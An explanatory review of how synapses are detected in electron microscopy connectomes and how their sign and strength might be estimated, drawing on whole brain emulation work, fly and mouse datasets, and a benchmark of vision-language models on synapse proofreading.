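# Identifying synapses and estimating their strength from brain scans

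## What must a brain scan reveal about a synapse?

A synapse is a junction through which one neuron acts on another. Most synapses in the mammalian brain are chemical, meaning that the sending neuron releases a substance called a neurotransmitter and the receiving neuron responds to it electrically. Electron microscopy, which forms images with electrons instead of light, can show single synapses in chemically fixed brain tissue. Researchers can use a long series of these images to build a connectome, a map of the neurons in a piece of nervous tissue and the synapses between them.

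A connectome records which neurons connect, but turning it into a working model also requires knowing how strongly each synapse acts. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) considers this problem for the most demanding model of this kind, a whole brain emulation, which is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's own causal workings at a chosen level of detail. Making one from a scan would require using still pictures of fixed tissue to estimate numbers that describe how the living synapses behaved.

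### From spike to response

A neuron signals with spikes, brief electrical pulses that travel along its output fibre, the axon. The axon has small swellings called boutons, each of which stores tiny packets of neurotransmitter called vesicles. *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles* (Körber and Kuner, 2016) describes what happens when a spike reaches a bouton. The spike changes the voltage across the bouton's membrane, which opens calcium channels and lets calcium flow in. The calcium binds to a sensor on the vesicles, and one or more vesicles fuse with the membrane and release their neurotransmitter into the cleft, the narrow gap between this neuron and the next.

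Fusion happens at the active zone, a patch of the bouton's membrane with its own dense meshwork of proteins. Only a small fraction of a bouton's vesicles can fuse at any moment. A vesicle must first attach to the active zone (docking) and then go through the molecular steps that make it ready for release (priming). Even then, release is a matter of chance. At a typical forebrain synapse, only about 15% of arriving spikes make a vesicle fuse, according to Körber and Kuner.

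The receptors are on the other side of the cleft. Dürst, Wiegert and colleagues (2022) simulated how glutamate, the transmitter at most excitatory synapses, crosses to them in *Vesicular release probability sets the strength of individual Schaffer collateral synapses*. In the simulation, the 3,000 glutamate molecules from a single vesicle filled a 20-nanometre cleft within 10 microseconds. Free glutamate disappears from the cleft in roughly 100 microseconds. In that time, some of it binds to AMPA receptors, channels that open and let current into the receiving neuron. The receptors sit in the postsynaptic density, a protein-rich patch on the receiving side. At most excitatory synapses in the cortex, this patch is on a dendritic spine, a small protrusion with a head and a neck.

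Some of this machinery is easy to see in an electron micrograph. The vesicles appear as small round profiles clustered inside the bouton, and the cleft as a thin gap between two membranes. The postsynaptic density is a dark, flattened band, 80 to 500 nanometres long in one kind of mouse hippocampal neuron, according to Maiellano, Scandella and Francolini (2023) in *Exploiting volume electron microscopy to investigate structural plasticity and stability*. The active zone is harder to see because, they note, in mammalian brains it is only occasionally visible, as thin dark projections under the membrane. A vesicle that touches the membrane, called a docked vesicle, is not necessarily able to fuse with it. Dürst and colleagues cite a count of 10 to 12 docked vesicles per active zone in rapidly frozen hippocampal tissue, but their own measurements of release suggested that about three were ready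 to fuse.

### What a model needs to know

To put a synapse into a model, a modeller has to know that it exists and which two neurons it joins, and the connectome provides both. The modeller also needs to know the synapse's sign, which is whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. An excitatory synapse brings the receiving neuron closer to firing and an inhibitory one holds it back, so getting the sign wrong reverses the synapse's effect in the model.

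A scan must also reveal synaptic strength, the average electrical response of the receiving neuron to one spike in the sending neuron. When spikes follow one another closely, the response may grow (facilitation) or shrink (depression) over milliseconds to seconds, which neuroscientists call short-term plasticity. Slower changes, over minutes to hours, underlie learning. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that an emulation whose synapses never changed would probably resemble a severely confused person who could form no new memories.

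A synapse's existence, sign, strength and behaviour over time are separate facts, and an image that establishes one may not reveal another.

### Strength as a product of three numbers

Neuroscientists break strength down with a formula that goes back to the 1950s and to the junction between nerve and muscle in the frog. Bernard Katz and colleagues noticed that the muscle produced small electrical responses spontaneously, and that these matched the smallest responses a nerve impulse could evoke. According to *Approaches and Limitations in the Investigation of Synaptic Transmission and Plasticity*, this led them to propose that transmitter comes in packets of standard size, each released whole or not at all. The average response is then

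mean response = N × Pv × q

where N is the number of release sites (places in the active zone where one vesicle can be released), Pv is the chance that a given site releases its vesicle when a spike arrives, and q, the quantal size, is the response to one vesicle.

A related formula gives the chance that a spike releases anything at all. Each site stays shut with probability 1 − Pv. If the sites act independently, an assumption that *Local Design Principles at Hippocampal Synapses Revealed by an Energy-Information Trade-Off* makes explicit, all N stay shut together with probability (1 − Pv)^N, and so

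chance of at least one release = 1 − (1 − Pv)^N.

The numbers in this table are invented, and chosen to be round.

| Invented synapse | N | Pv | q | Mean response | Chance of at least one release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.1 | 0.1 mV | 0.04 mV | 34% |
| B | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 mV | 0.20 mV | 94% |
| C | 10 | 0.2 | 0.1 mV | 0.20 mV | 89% |

For synapse A, the mean response is 4 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.04 millivolts. The probability that none of its four sites releases is 0.9^4, or about 0.66, so there is about a 34% chance that at least one does. Synapse B has the same number of sites and the same quantal size but is five times as strong because its Pv is higher. Even a perfect count of release sites and receptors from a scan would not distinguish A from B, unless Pv also left some visible trace.

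A modeller cannot predict how a synapse will respond to a burst from its strength for a single spike alone. Synapses B and C, for example, are equally strong for a single spike. Suppose that every site starts with a ready vesicle and a second spike comes before any empty site has refilled, with Pv unchanged. The first spike uses half of B's vesicles on average and a fifth of C's, so the mean response to the second spike falls to 0.10 millivolts at B and 0.16 at C.

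Real synapses vary in this way. Dürst and colleagues put a fluorescent glutamate sensor into single neurons in cultured slices of rat hippocampus, triggered one spike at a time, and measured the flash at individual boutons over many trials. They did this in a bath with little calcium, close to the level in an awake animal, and in one with four times as much, in either order. They then fitted N, Pv and q to both sets of flashes, letting only Pv differ between the baths. Across 27 boutons, the median N was 3, and the median Pv was 0.08 in low calcium and 0.79 in high calcium.

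In low calcium, Pv ranged from 0.01 to 0.23. For a synapse with three release sites, the formula gives a release on about 3% of spikes at the lowest Pv and 54% at the highest. Dürst and colleagues found that strength tracked Pv closely in low calcium (R² = 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit) but did not track N. In high calcium, strength depended on both Pv and N, and neither dominated.

Some of the 0.85 correlation is built in, because they calculated strength by multiplying the three estimates together. Their q was the brightness of a glutamate sensor on the sending side, so the comparison left out differences in receptors between synapses. Several combinations of N and Pv also fitted the data almost equally well, and they chose the smallest N that did. The spread in Pv still holds despite these limits, and a second study supports it. *Independent Regulation of Basal Neurotransmitter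 Release Efficacy by Variable Ca2+ Influx* (Ermolyuk, Alder and colleagues, 2012) used a different imaging method in cultured hippocampal neurons and also found that the fusion probability of ready vesicles accounts for much of the variation in release between boutons. It notes that the chance of release varies widely even among synapses on the same axon. A modeller therefore cannot look up one value per neuron.

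The same experiments also showed short-term plasticity. When Dürst and colleagues recorded electrically from seven connected pairs of neurons and triggered two spikes 48 milliseconds apart, the second response was typically 156% of the first in low calcium and 86% in high calcium. The invented synapses above can only weaken, because their Pv stays fixed. In real synapses, calcium can raise the release probability of the remaining vesicles, which counteracts the loss of those already released.

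### What the images offered in 2008

Sandberg and Bostrom's report, which grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford, lists the capabilities that an emulation would need. It distinguishes synapse identification, which means finding the synapses and working out what they connect, from parameter estimation, which means finding the numbers that govern how cells and synapses function. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that software could learn to identify synapses, but they called estimating parameters from images the "hardest and currently least understood issue" in interpreting a scan.

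The criteria for identifying a synapse were those that microscopists already used: vesicles next to a density on the sending side, dark material in the cleft, and densities on the inner faces of both membranes. The workshop's consensus was that a scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres, since the thinnest axons and spine necks are only about 50 nanometres across.

A synapse's sign, meaning whether it is excitatory or inhibitory, is the functional property easiest to determine from images. Cortical synapses mostly fall into two types. Asymmetrical (type I) synapses, 75 to 95% of the total, have a prominent postsynaptic density, while symmetrical (type II) synapses, the other 5 to 25%, have a thin one. Type I synapses are mainly excitatory and type II synapses appear to be inhibitory, though Sandberg and Bostrom warned of exceptions.

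A synapse's location also helps show whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. *Ultrastructure of Synapses in the Mammalian Brain* (Harris and Weinberg, 2012) observes that inhibitory synapses usually sit on the cell body or the nearby dendritic shaft, whereas the excitatory synapses it reviews sit on spines. Vesicles help a little too. *Ultrastructural Synaptic Differences in the Central Inferior Colliculus in the 3xTG Mouse* reports that, in this auditory region, asymmetric synapses have round, uniform vesicles and symmetric synapses often have irregular ones.

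The exact transmitter is harder to identify than the sign. Sandberg and Bostrom noted that large vesicles with dense cores appear to contain noradrenaline, dopamine or serotonin, and that even larger ones contain neuropeptides, which are small signalling proteins. Small clear vesicles hold the common small-molecule transmitters. They found nothing else in a vesicle's appearance that would identify its contents.

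According to *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, "one of the major unresolved issues" for whole brain emulation is whether a synapse's form reveals its strength and transmitter. The paper cites some encouraging signs. Long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength after intense use, probably changes the size and curvature of a synapse and can leave gaps in the postsynaptic density.

Silent synapses, however, have no working AMPA receptors, so they give no response while the receiving neuron is at its resting voltage. According to the literature Sandberg and Bostrom relied on, they look like any other synapse in a micrograph, so a modeller working from the images alone could not tell that these connections do nothing at rest. Sandberg and Bostrom took this to suggest that function cannot be inferred from structure under the electron microscope. That is a strong conclusion to draw from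 one case, which shows that appearance can mislead about strength but not how often it does. As a practical step, they suggested also staining the tissue for AMPA receptors using array tomography, which combines molecular labels with images of structure.

How much is missing becomes clear from a table they took from the neuroscientist Henry Markram, which sets out the data needed to reconstruct a small neural circuit. Under structural connectivity come things one could in principle count in a scan, such as the number of synapses and how many of them make up each connection. The entries under functional connectivity are of another sort:

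- the conductances of synapses and of whole connections, that is, how easily current passes when the receptors open
- the types of receptor, their permeability to different ions, and their reversal potentials (the voltage at which the current changes direction, which bears on sign)
- the probabilities of release
- the time constants of depression and facilitation, which set how long each effect lasts
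- the long-term plasticities

Physiologists normally get such numbers by making one neuron fire and recording from the other, which nobody can do in fixed tissue. The computing burden is small by comparison. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that models of short-term plasticity usually add only one to three variables per synapse, but researchers still have to find the values for each synapse.

They suggested a way to test whether a scan of structure is enough for whole brain emulation. Researchers could scan a piece of nervous tissue whose function is already known and see which ways of interpreting the images, if any, recover that function. If none did, emulation would need a hybrid method or a new kind of scan.

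### The same problem in 2025

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the progress since 2008. Researchers had mapped complete connectomes of adult fruit fly brains, and software had detected 523 million synapses in a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. But the report says that inferring function directly from structure "remains an unsolved challenge", which is close to the verdict from 2008.

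Synaptic strength depends on molecular features that electron microscopy captures very little about, such as which transmitter a synapse uses, which receptors it has, and how its ion channels are distributed. One possible remedy is expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve synapses and keeps molecular labels in place.

Zanichelli and colleagues also present the problem as more urgent than it was in 2008. Scanning fixed tissue can take as long as necessary, but recording requires a living animal, and they expect single-cell recordings in large brains to stay sparse for the foreseeable future. Most synapses in a mapped mammalian brain would then have no measurements of their own. They propose to learn the relation between structure and function in worms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, where researchers can hope to record from and map the same individual,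 and then apply it to larger brains. Such paired data are still exceptionally rare. Where recordings are missing, a modeller has to infer the parameters from structure alone, which by their account leaves many parameters unconstrained.

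## How are synapses found in brain images, and how reliably?

A connectome starts with a list of synapses. Large scans contain far too many to mark by hand, so researchers label a small sample and train software to find the rest. Three datasets are large enough to need this approach. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* (Bae, Baptiste and colleagues, 2025) describes MICrONS, the scan of mouse visual cortex mentioned earlier. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) describes FlyWire, a map of a female fruit fly's brain that covers 139,255 neurons. In September 2026, Google Research and the Janelia research campus published a map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* describes as the largest brain map so far.

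### From expert labels to a list of synapses

Experts start by marking every synapse they can recognise in a few small blocks of images. FlyWire's synapses come from a detector that Buhmann and colleagues built independently and published in 2021. They trained it on three cubes, each 5 micrometres on a side, containing a total of 1,965 synapses. All three cubes came from the calyx, part of a brain structure that flies need for learning about smells.

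A neural network then examines every voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel. The MICrONS network marks the synaptic contacts. The Buhmann detector, called Synful, instead estimates whether each voxel belongs to a receiving site and produces an arrow from there to the sending site (described in Mohinta, Franco-Barranco and colleagues, 2025, *Towards Generalized Synapse Detection Across Invertebrate Species*).

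The next step turns marked voxels into separate synapses. Synful keeps the voxels that score above a threshold, joins those that touch, and takes a point deep inside each clump as the receiving point. Then

sending point = receiving point + arrow.

By this stage, other software has divided the images into neurons, a step called segmentation. Looking up which neuron contains each of the two points identifies the synapse's sender and receiver.

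Buhmann and colleagues' list had about 244 million candidates. Dorkenwald and colleagues dropped candidates that had an end outside any segment or scored poorly on a second network, which looks for clefts. They also removed duplicates, meaning detections within 100 nanometres of each other that joined the same two partners. About 130 million candidates remained.

Proofreaders mostly check the neurons, correcting the segmentation software, which sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. FlyWire took about three million such edits, or roughly 33 person-years, but nobody proofread its synapses by hand.

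### Precision and recall

A detector can mark synapses that aren't there or miss real ones. Precision is the share of its detections that are real, and recall is the share of real synapses that it detects. Suppose a block of tissue holds 100 synapses and the detector marks 90 places, 81 of them correctly. Its precision is 81/90, or 90%, and its recall is 81/100, or 81%. Lowering the threshold for a detection usually raises recall and lowers precision.

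Experts measure both by marking every synapse in some test blocks and comparing their marks with the software's. For *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (2026), which maps a female fly's brain and nerve cord, experts marked the synapses in 16 blocks without seeing the software's predictions.

Bae and colleagues tested the MICrONS detector against 8,611 hand-marked synapses in 70 blocks and estimated its precision at 96% and its recall at 89%. If those blocks are typical, about 503 million of its 524 million detections are real and 21 million are false. The real total would then be about 565 million (503 million/0.89), so the software would have missed about 62 million. On a separate set of 191 synapses, it assigned the partners correctly 98% of the time.

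Dorkenwald and colleagues give no overall precision or recall for FlyWire's synapses, but they say that missed synapses are the main error and that performance varies by region and is particularly poor for sensory neurons. They attribute this to labels that covered only a few regions. The closest thing to an overall figure is for connections, where a connection is all the synapses from one neuron to another. According to *The exponential distance rule-based network model predicts topology*, Buhmann and colleagues put the accuracy of connections at about 95% after excluding connections with fewer than five synapses. That figure is not comparable with the MICrONS percentages, which are for single synapses.

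In other fly maps, accuracy for some cell types or regions can be well below the average. Scheffer and colleagues (2020), in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*, sampled synapses from 1,735 neurons and checked whether each was real and assigned to the right neuron. Median precision was 88%, but for one cell type only 12% of the sampled outgoing synapses were correct. An earlier version of *Distributed control circuits* reports 68% precision and 95% recall in one block from a known problem area.

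All these figures are for chemical synapses. At an electrical synapse, current passes directly between two neurons through channels, without any transmitter. FlyWire leaves out electrical synapses because identifying them will need higher-resolution images, according to Dorkenwald and colleagues. Their images have voxels of 4 × 4 × 40 nanometres, and the two membranes at an electrical synapse almost touch. The connectome of the worm *C. elegans* includes electrical synapses, so the omission is a limit of the fly images and not of electron microscopy in general. A model built from FlyWire alone has no electrical coupling, and Kyllmann and Keesey (2026), in *Connectomes*, list such coupling among the things a wiring diagram cannot specify by itself.

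### One sender, several receivers

Most mouse synapses join one sender to one receiver. At a typical fly synapse, a single sending site, marked by a T-shaped structure called a T-bar, faces several receivers. *Connectome-driven neural inventory of a complete visual system* (2025) reports 287 T-bars and 2,425 receiving partners in test blocks from the male fly's visual system, or more than eight partners per T-bar. FlyWire records every sender–receiver pair as a separate synapse, so fly and mouse totals do not measure quite the same thing.

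Each of those receivers must be separately assigned to the correct neuron, and most of them sit on fine twigs that segmentation software often fails to attach to the rest of the neuron. In FlyWire, 94% of sending ends lie on proofread neurons, but only 45% of receiving ends do. Raising that 45% to just 50% would require proofreading over 700,000 more fragments. The problem is milder in the mouse data. One fully proofread neuron in MICrONS makes 1,412 output synapses, and about a quarter of them land on fragments that don't belong to any identified cell.

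The receiving side is also harder to see. Mohinta and colleagues note that the densities there are often faint in images of insect brains. They trained a detector on samples from four insect datasets and measured its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and is 1 for a perfect detector. The detector scored 0.76 on sending sites and 0.57 on receiving sites. Detectors also transfer poorly to new datasets. When the team trained its detector on one adult fly dataset and tested it on a tiny wasp, it scored zero on both kinds of site. A new scan therefore usually needs new expert labels.

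### How errors reach the connectome

Detection errors do less harm to connections that consist of many synapses. With a recall of 89%, a connection with a single synapse is missed 11% of the time. If misses are independent, a connection with four synapses is missed entirely with probability 0.11^4, or about once in 7,000 cases. False detections scattered at random also seldom fall on the same pair of neurons. *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics* (2017) applies this kind of reasoning to mouse cortex, where a connection averages 4.3 synapses, and estimates a recall of 97.1% and a precision of 98.5% for whole connections.

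FlyWire's cutoff follows the same logic. In their analyses, Dorkenwald and colleagues count a connection only if it has at least five synapses, which leaves 2.7 million connections. They call this cutoff "reasonable but arbitrary", and a companion study of the visual system used two. The full list is public, but the table of connections that many researchers download already has the five-synapse cutoff applied. The analyses in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture* (2026), for example, therefore exclude partners connected by fewer than five synapses.

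The five-synapse cutoff can also remove connections that are not weak. Only 54.5 million of FlyWire's 130 million detected synapses, about 42%, join two proofread neurons. If each synapse of a ten-synapse connection had a 42% chance of being included in the map, all ten would be lost only 0.4% of the time, but fewer than five would be included about 58% of the time, putting the connection below the cutoff. This estimate is rough because it treats synapses as independent, while those on the same twig are kept or lost together.

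The weakest assumption in all of these calculations is that detection errors are independent. If a detector does badly on sensory neurons, it undercounts most of their connections at once, and no cutoff can correct this.

Differences in imaging and detection may greatly change how many synapses are found in a dataset. Stürner, Brooks and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative connectomics of Drosophila descending and ascending neurons*, compared the nerve cords of a male fly, with 75 million identified synapses, and a female fly, with 45 million. Different teams had imaged the two cords with different kinds of electron microscope and used different detection software. For DNa02, a type of neuron that makes a walking fly turn, connections in the female had on average about 0.42 times as many synapses as the same connections in the male. When Stürner and colleagues instead compared each connection's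 share of the receiving neuron's input, the ratio rose to 0.69. They suspect that most of the difference is technical, though with one animal of each sex they cannot rule out biology. A modeller who estimates strength from raw synapse counts would make connections in the female much weaker than those in the male, perhaps only because the two cords were imaged and analysed differently.

### Can general-purpose AI models do the checking?

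Checking a detection requires a quick decision about a small image. People now give this sort of task to vision-language models, AI systems that take images and text and answer in words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language Models on Synapse and Neuron Proofreading in Connectomics*, tested 19 open models and two closed ones, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, whose makers have since released newer models.

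Each question included one image about 2 micrometres across. In the presence task, the model had to determine whether there was a synapse at a spot marked with a yellow circle. In the polarity task, it had to identify which of a synapse's two partners, marked A and B, was the sender. The fly images came from the same three hand-labelled cubes that Buhmann and colleagues used, and the mouse images came from MICrONS. Random guessing would score 50% on both tasks.

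Without worked examples, most open models did no better than guessing, with a median score of 50.0%, and many gave the same answer every time. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 77.2% on fly polarity, but both closed models scored only 59.7% on fly presence. Adding four worked examples helped the closed models and the largest open ones, mainly on fly images.

Fine-tuning helped far more. Li and colleagues added a small set of weights to each open model and trained only those, using a few thousand labelled images. They also trained three specialist networks, which are ordinary image classifiers. The table gives the best score of any model in each setting.

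| Task | No examples | Four examples | Fine-tuned | Specialist network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, presence | 73.6% | 81.8% | 85.5% | 85.6% |
| Fly, polarity | 77.2% | 83.2% | 91.1% | 82.6% |
| Mouse, presence | 60.9% | 64.4% | 93.5% | 96.4% |
| Mouse, polarity | 66.6% | 66.9% | 94.5% | 95.6% |

The presence scores are a poor guide to how well a model would search a whole brain, because half the test images showed a synapse, whereas most places in a brain have none. If 1 in 100 candidate points were a synapse, and a model classified 93.5% of both synapses and empty points correctly, then out of 10,000 points it would find about 94 of the 100 synapses but mislabel about 640 empty points as synapses, a precision of 13%. The empty test points were also fairly easy, since they lay at least 256 nanometres from any cleft. The mouse labels came from MICrONS's automatic synapse table, so the mouse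 scores partly measure agreement with another detector.

Li and colleagues also tested three of the open models on segmentation errors, which can assign synapses to the wrong neurons. After fine-tuning on mouse and fly images, the best of them identified wrongly merged neurons in human tissue with 77.3% accuracy, compared with 66.9% for the best specialist model. Synapse detectors transfer badly between datasets, so this ability to work on a new species may prove more useful than the small differences in the table, but Li and colleagues did not test it for synapse detection.

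### From transmitter to sign

A modeller also needs to know the sign of each synapse on the list, meaning whether it is excitatory or inhibitory. In mouse cortex, the modeller can usually infer this from the sending cell. Bae and colleagues describe software that distinguishes excitatory from inhibitory neurons by features of the cell body and nucleus. This works for any synapse whose axon proofreaders have traced back to its cell body.

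In the fly, researchers start by identifying the transmitter. Eckstein and colleagues (2024) trained a network to recognise it from electron microscope images alone, using 3,025 neurons whose transmitter was already known. For each synapse, the network gives a probability for each of six transmitters: acetylcholine, glutamate, GABA, serotonin, dopamine and octopamine. Dorkenwald and colleagues report that it identified the correct transmitter for 87% of synapses, and for 94% of neurons when each neuron was assigned the most common prediction among its synapses.

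That gain from voting is surprisingly small. If errors were independent, a vote among three synapses would be right at least 95% of the time, and fly neurons usually have many more. The errors must therefore cluster, with the network misclassifying most of the synapses in certain neurons. Voting also assumes that a neuron releases the same transmitter at all its synapses, although some fly neurons release more than one.

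Even a correctly identified transmitter does not always determine whether a synapse is excitatory or inhibitory, because that also depends on the receptors on the receiving side. Stürner and colleagues point out that glutamate can be either, but Dorkenwald and colleagues treat it as inhibitory, along with GABA, and treat acetylcholine as excitatory. The fly maps contain no data on receptors.

One of FlyWire's results depends on this assumption. Dorkenwald and colleagues traced the pathways from the ocelli, three simple eyes on top of the fly's head, to neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Some neurons along these pathways receive glutamate from the eye on their own side and acetylcholine from the eye on the other. The researchers treat glutamate as inhibitory and acetylcholine as excitatory, and propose that the circuit compares the two eyes and rolls the fly towards the light. If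 glutamate were excitatory at these synapses, the two signals would add instead of opposing each other, and the proposed mechanism would not work.

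## How well does a synapse's size predict its strength?

The software that detects synapses can also measure them, so a connectome can include an estimate of each synapse's size with little extra work. If size predicted strength well, a modeller could use size to fill in much of what the wiring diagram leaves out.

There are good reasons to expect larger synapses to be stronger. Size is usually measured as the area of the postsynaptic density, and a larger density holds more receptors, which can raise the quantal size q. A larger active zone also has room for more release sites (N). *Variability in the Munc13-1 content of excitatory release sites* describes an experiment by Pulido and colleagues on inhibitory synapses with a single active zone each. These synapses had one to six release sites, and those with more sites also had a larger q. Because the number of receptors at such synapses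 rises in proportion to their area, they concluded that the number of release sites does too. In *Release probability of hippocampal glutamatergic terminals scales with the size of the active zone*, Holderith, Lorincz and colleagues (2012) found that larger active zones at excitatory synapses in the hippocampus have proportionally more calcium channels and a higher probability of release.

These effects could multiply. If N and q both grew in proportion to area and Pv stayed the same, doubling a synapse's area would quadruple its mean response. If only N grew, the response would double. We can't tell from anatomy alone which of these happens.

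### Do the parts of a synapse grow together?

In living tissue, researchers usually measure the volume of the spine head with a light microscope and use it as a substitute for the density itself. The correlation between the two, r, shows how good a substitute it is. It is 1 when two quantities rise together perfectly and 0 when they show no tendency to rise or fall together.

In *Geometry and the Organizational Principle of Spine Synapses along a Dendrite*, Parajuli, Urakubo and colleagues (2020) used electron microscopy to reconstruct 2,078 spines from several regions of the mouse brain. The table shows how closely head volume tracked density area in each region, and how much head volume varied.

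| Region | Correlation of head volume with density area | Largest head volume ÷ smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Hippocampal CA1, nearer the cell bodies | 0.80 | 124 |
| Hippocampal CA1, outermost layer | 0.89 | 35 |
| Somatosensory cortex | 0.86 | 159 |
| Striatum | 0.80 | 204 |
| Cerebellum | 0.42 | 11 |

The figure for the cerebellum may be low partly because its spine heads vary little in size. Small measurement errors and incidental differences in shape then obscure more of the relation.

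The sending side seems to scale with synapse size too. Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015), in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, measured 287 complete spines in a block of rat hippocampus and found that synapses with larger postsynaptic densities and spine heads had more docked vesicles.

The volume of a dendritic spine and the area of its postsynaptic density (PSD) can correlate strongly overall but more weakly among spines of similar size. Borczyk, Śliwińska and colleagues (2019), in *Neuronal plasticity affects correlation between the size of dendritic spine and its postsynaptic density*, looked for this in cultured slices of hippocampus. They grouped each spine with others of similar volume, in sets of 14 to 24, and tested whether volume and PSD area correlated within each set. For about 35% of spines, mostly those with volumes of 0.04 to 0.1 cubic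 micrometres, the correlation was not statistically significant. Two medium-sized spines of nearly equal volume could differ 2.2-fold in PSD area.

Volume and density may still be related in medium-sized spines, because each set was small and covered a narrow range of volumes, which makes a real correlation harder to detect. But the 2.2-fold difference suggests that estimating any one spine's density from its volume could be inaccurate.

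Borczyk and colleagues also treated some slices with drugs that strengthen synapses and fixed them 30 minutes later. The densities had grown more than the spines, so a spine of a given volume now had a larger density. A modeller with electron microscope images can avoid this problem by measuring the density directly.

### Stimulating one spine at a time

Researchers can test whether larger spines respond more strongly by using light to release glutamate beside them. They bathe the tissue in glutamate bound to a chemical "cage" that keeps it inactive, then aim a laser beside one spine to break the cage. *Two-Photon Uncaging of Glutamate* reports that in cultured neurons, the resulting currents matched those produced by single vesicles. The method tests only the receiving side of the synapse because it bypasses the vesicles.

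In *Dendritic spine geometry is critical for AMPA receptor expression in hippocampal CA1 pyramidal neurons*, Matsuzaki, Ellis-Davies and colleagues (2001) used two-photon glutamate uncaging to map working receptors on spines. Later work extended the method to living animals, and *Bidirectional in vivo structural dendritic spine plasticity revealed by two-photon glutamate uncaging* describes spine volume as tightly correlated with working glutamate receptors in both hippocampal slices from young animals and the adult mouse cortex.

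Parajuli and colleagues stimulated 140 spines in hippocampal slices while holding the neuron's voltage fixed, and larger spines produced larger currents. They then stimulated another 70 spines in cultured slices, let the voltage change freely, and measured the response at the cell body. Head width made no detectable difference (r = −0.07), but spines with longer necks produced smaller responses (r = −0.33). Among spines with similar head volumes, the average response was 0.92 millivolts for 35 with long necks and 1.66 millivolts for 35 with short necks.

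A long, thin spine neck resists the flow of current, so less of the voltage change reaches the rest of the neuron. Parajuli and colleagues therefore suggest estimating a synapse's strength by dividing density area by neck length. Both are visible in electron microscope images, and neck length had little or no correlation with head volume in any region, so it would add information that head volume doesn't provide. But their recordings and electron microscope images came from different spines, so the proposed ratio is untested. They also measured the stimulated heads with a light microscope, which cannot resolve the density. The result for head width therefore doesn't rule out an effect of density area on the voltage at the cell body.

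### Which kind of size matters for release?

Branco, Marra and Staras (2010) tested the sending side in *Examining size–strength relationships at hippocampal synapses*. They triggered 30 spikes, one per second, in cultured rat neurons surrounded by a dye. When a vesicle releases its contents, the bouton retrieves the vesicle's membrane and forms a new vesicle, which traps some of the dye. They then fixed the neurons and converted the dye into a dark material visible under the electron microscope. At one bouton they counted 18 dark vesicles, or 0.6 per spike, which estimates N × Pv in the formula for strength.

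Release correlated moderately with the number of docked vesicles (r = 0.54, from 16 synapses), so a straight-line fit accounts for about 29% of the variation. Release had no detectable relation to the total number of vesicles (r = −0.16), probably because boutons differ in the share of their vesicles they use. When Branco and colleagues stimulated other boutons long enough to label every vesicle in use, that share varied from about 20% to 70%. A bouton with many vesicles may therefore hold most of them in reserve.

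The samples are small, but these findings and Holderith and colleagues' result suggest estimating a synapse's strength by measuring the active zone or its docked vesicles. The whole vesicle cluster is easier to see, but its size predicts strength poorly.

### Recording from synapses and then imaging them

The most direct test is to measure how strongly one living neuron responds to another, then find the synapses responsible. *Structure and function of a neocortical synapse* (Holler, Köstinger and colleagues, 2021) did this with pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, in slices of mouse somatosensory cortex.

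The University of Zurich's *Size of Connections between Nerve Cells Determines Signaling Strength* describes how researchers inserted glass electrodes into two neighbouring neurons, made one fire, and measured the response in the other. They also filled both cells with dye and used a light microscope to mark every place where the sending neuron's branches touched the receiving neuron's. They then used an electron microscope to determine which of these contacts were synapses and how large each synapse was.

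Holler and colleagues found a linear relation between size and strength. The formula predicts this if a larger area adds release sites while Pv and q stay about the same. If N and q both rose in proportion to area, strength would instead quadruple each time the area doubled.

They also estimated from the variation in the responses that a synapse has at least 2.7 release sites on average. This is close to the median of three that Dürst and colleagues estimated in the hippocampus. Many neuroscientists had assumed that a cortical synapse releases at most one vesicle per spike. If it can release several, a larger synapse can be stronger both because it releases more vesicles and because it has more receptors.

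This result is modellers' best justification for converting area into strength, because it links electrical responses to the synapses that produced them. But it covers only one kind of connection in one cortical area. A linear relation describes how average strength changes with size, and individual synapses can still lie far from the line.

### A weaker relation in living mice

Rais and Wiegert (2026), in *Functional synaptic connectivity shapes spine stability in the hippocampus*, imaged the same spines in awake mice every four days for over two weeks. They used red light to make neurons fire in hippocampal area CA3 on one side of the brain. The spines were on CA1 neurons on the other side, which receive input from CA3. A fluorescent sensor in these neurons brightened when calcium entered.

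Of 929 spines, 175 responded in at least one session. Among these, larger spines tended to give larger calcium responses, but the correlation was only 0.27, so volume accounted for about 7% of the variation. Most of the 175 responded in only one session, while 12.0% responded in two, 4.6% in three and 1.1% in four.

Noise could explain part of the gap between this and the closer relations in slices. Random errors in two measurements shrink the correlation between them:

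observed r = true r × √(reliability of volume × reliability of response)

where reliability is the share of the measured variation that reflects real differences between spines. Suppose the true correlation were 0.8. An observed value of 0.27 would then require a reliability of about 0.34 for both measurements. Rais and Wiegert found that two ways of estimating volume agreed closely, so volume may be the more reliable of the two. If its reliability were 0.8, that of the calcium response would have to be only about 0.14. A response that depends on chance release could be very noisy, but this is a lot of noise to assume.

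Calcium is also an indirect measure of synaptic strength. Most of it enters through NMDA receptors, a second kind of glutamate receptor, which pass little current until AMPA receptors have changed the spine's voltage. A weak synapse may not change the voltage enough, and Rais and Wiegert note that such synapses could fall below the study's detection threshold. Leaving them out narrows the range of strengths in the sample, which lowers the correlation. Small spines also tend to trap calcium better than large ones, so the signal may understate how much stronger the large spines are.

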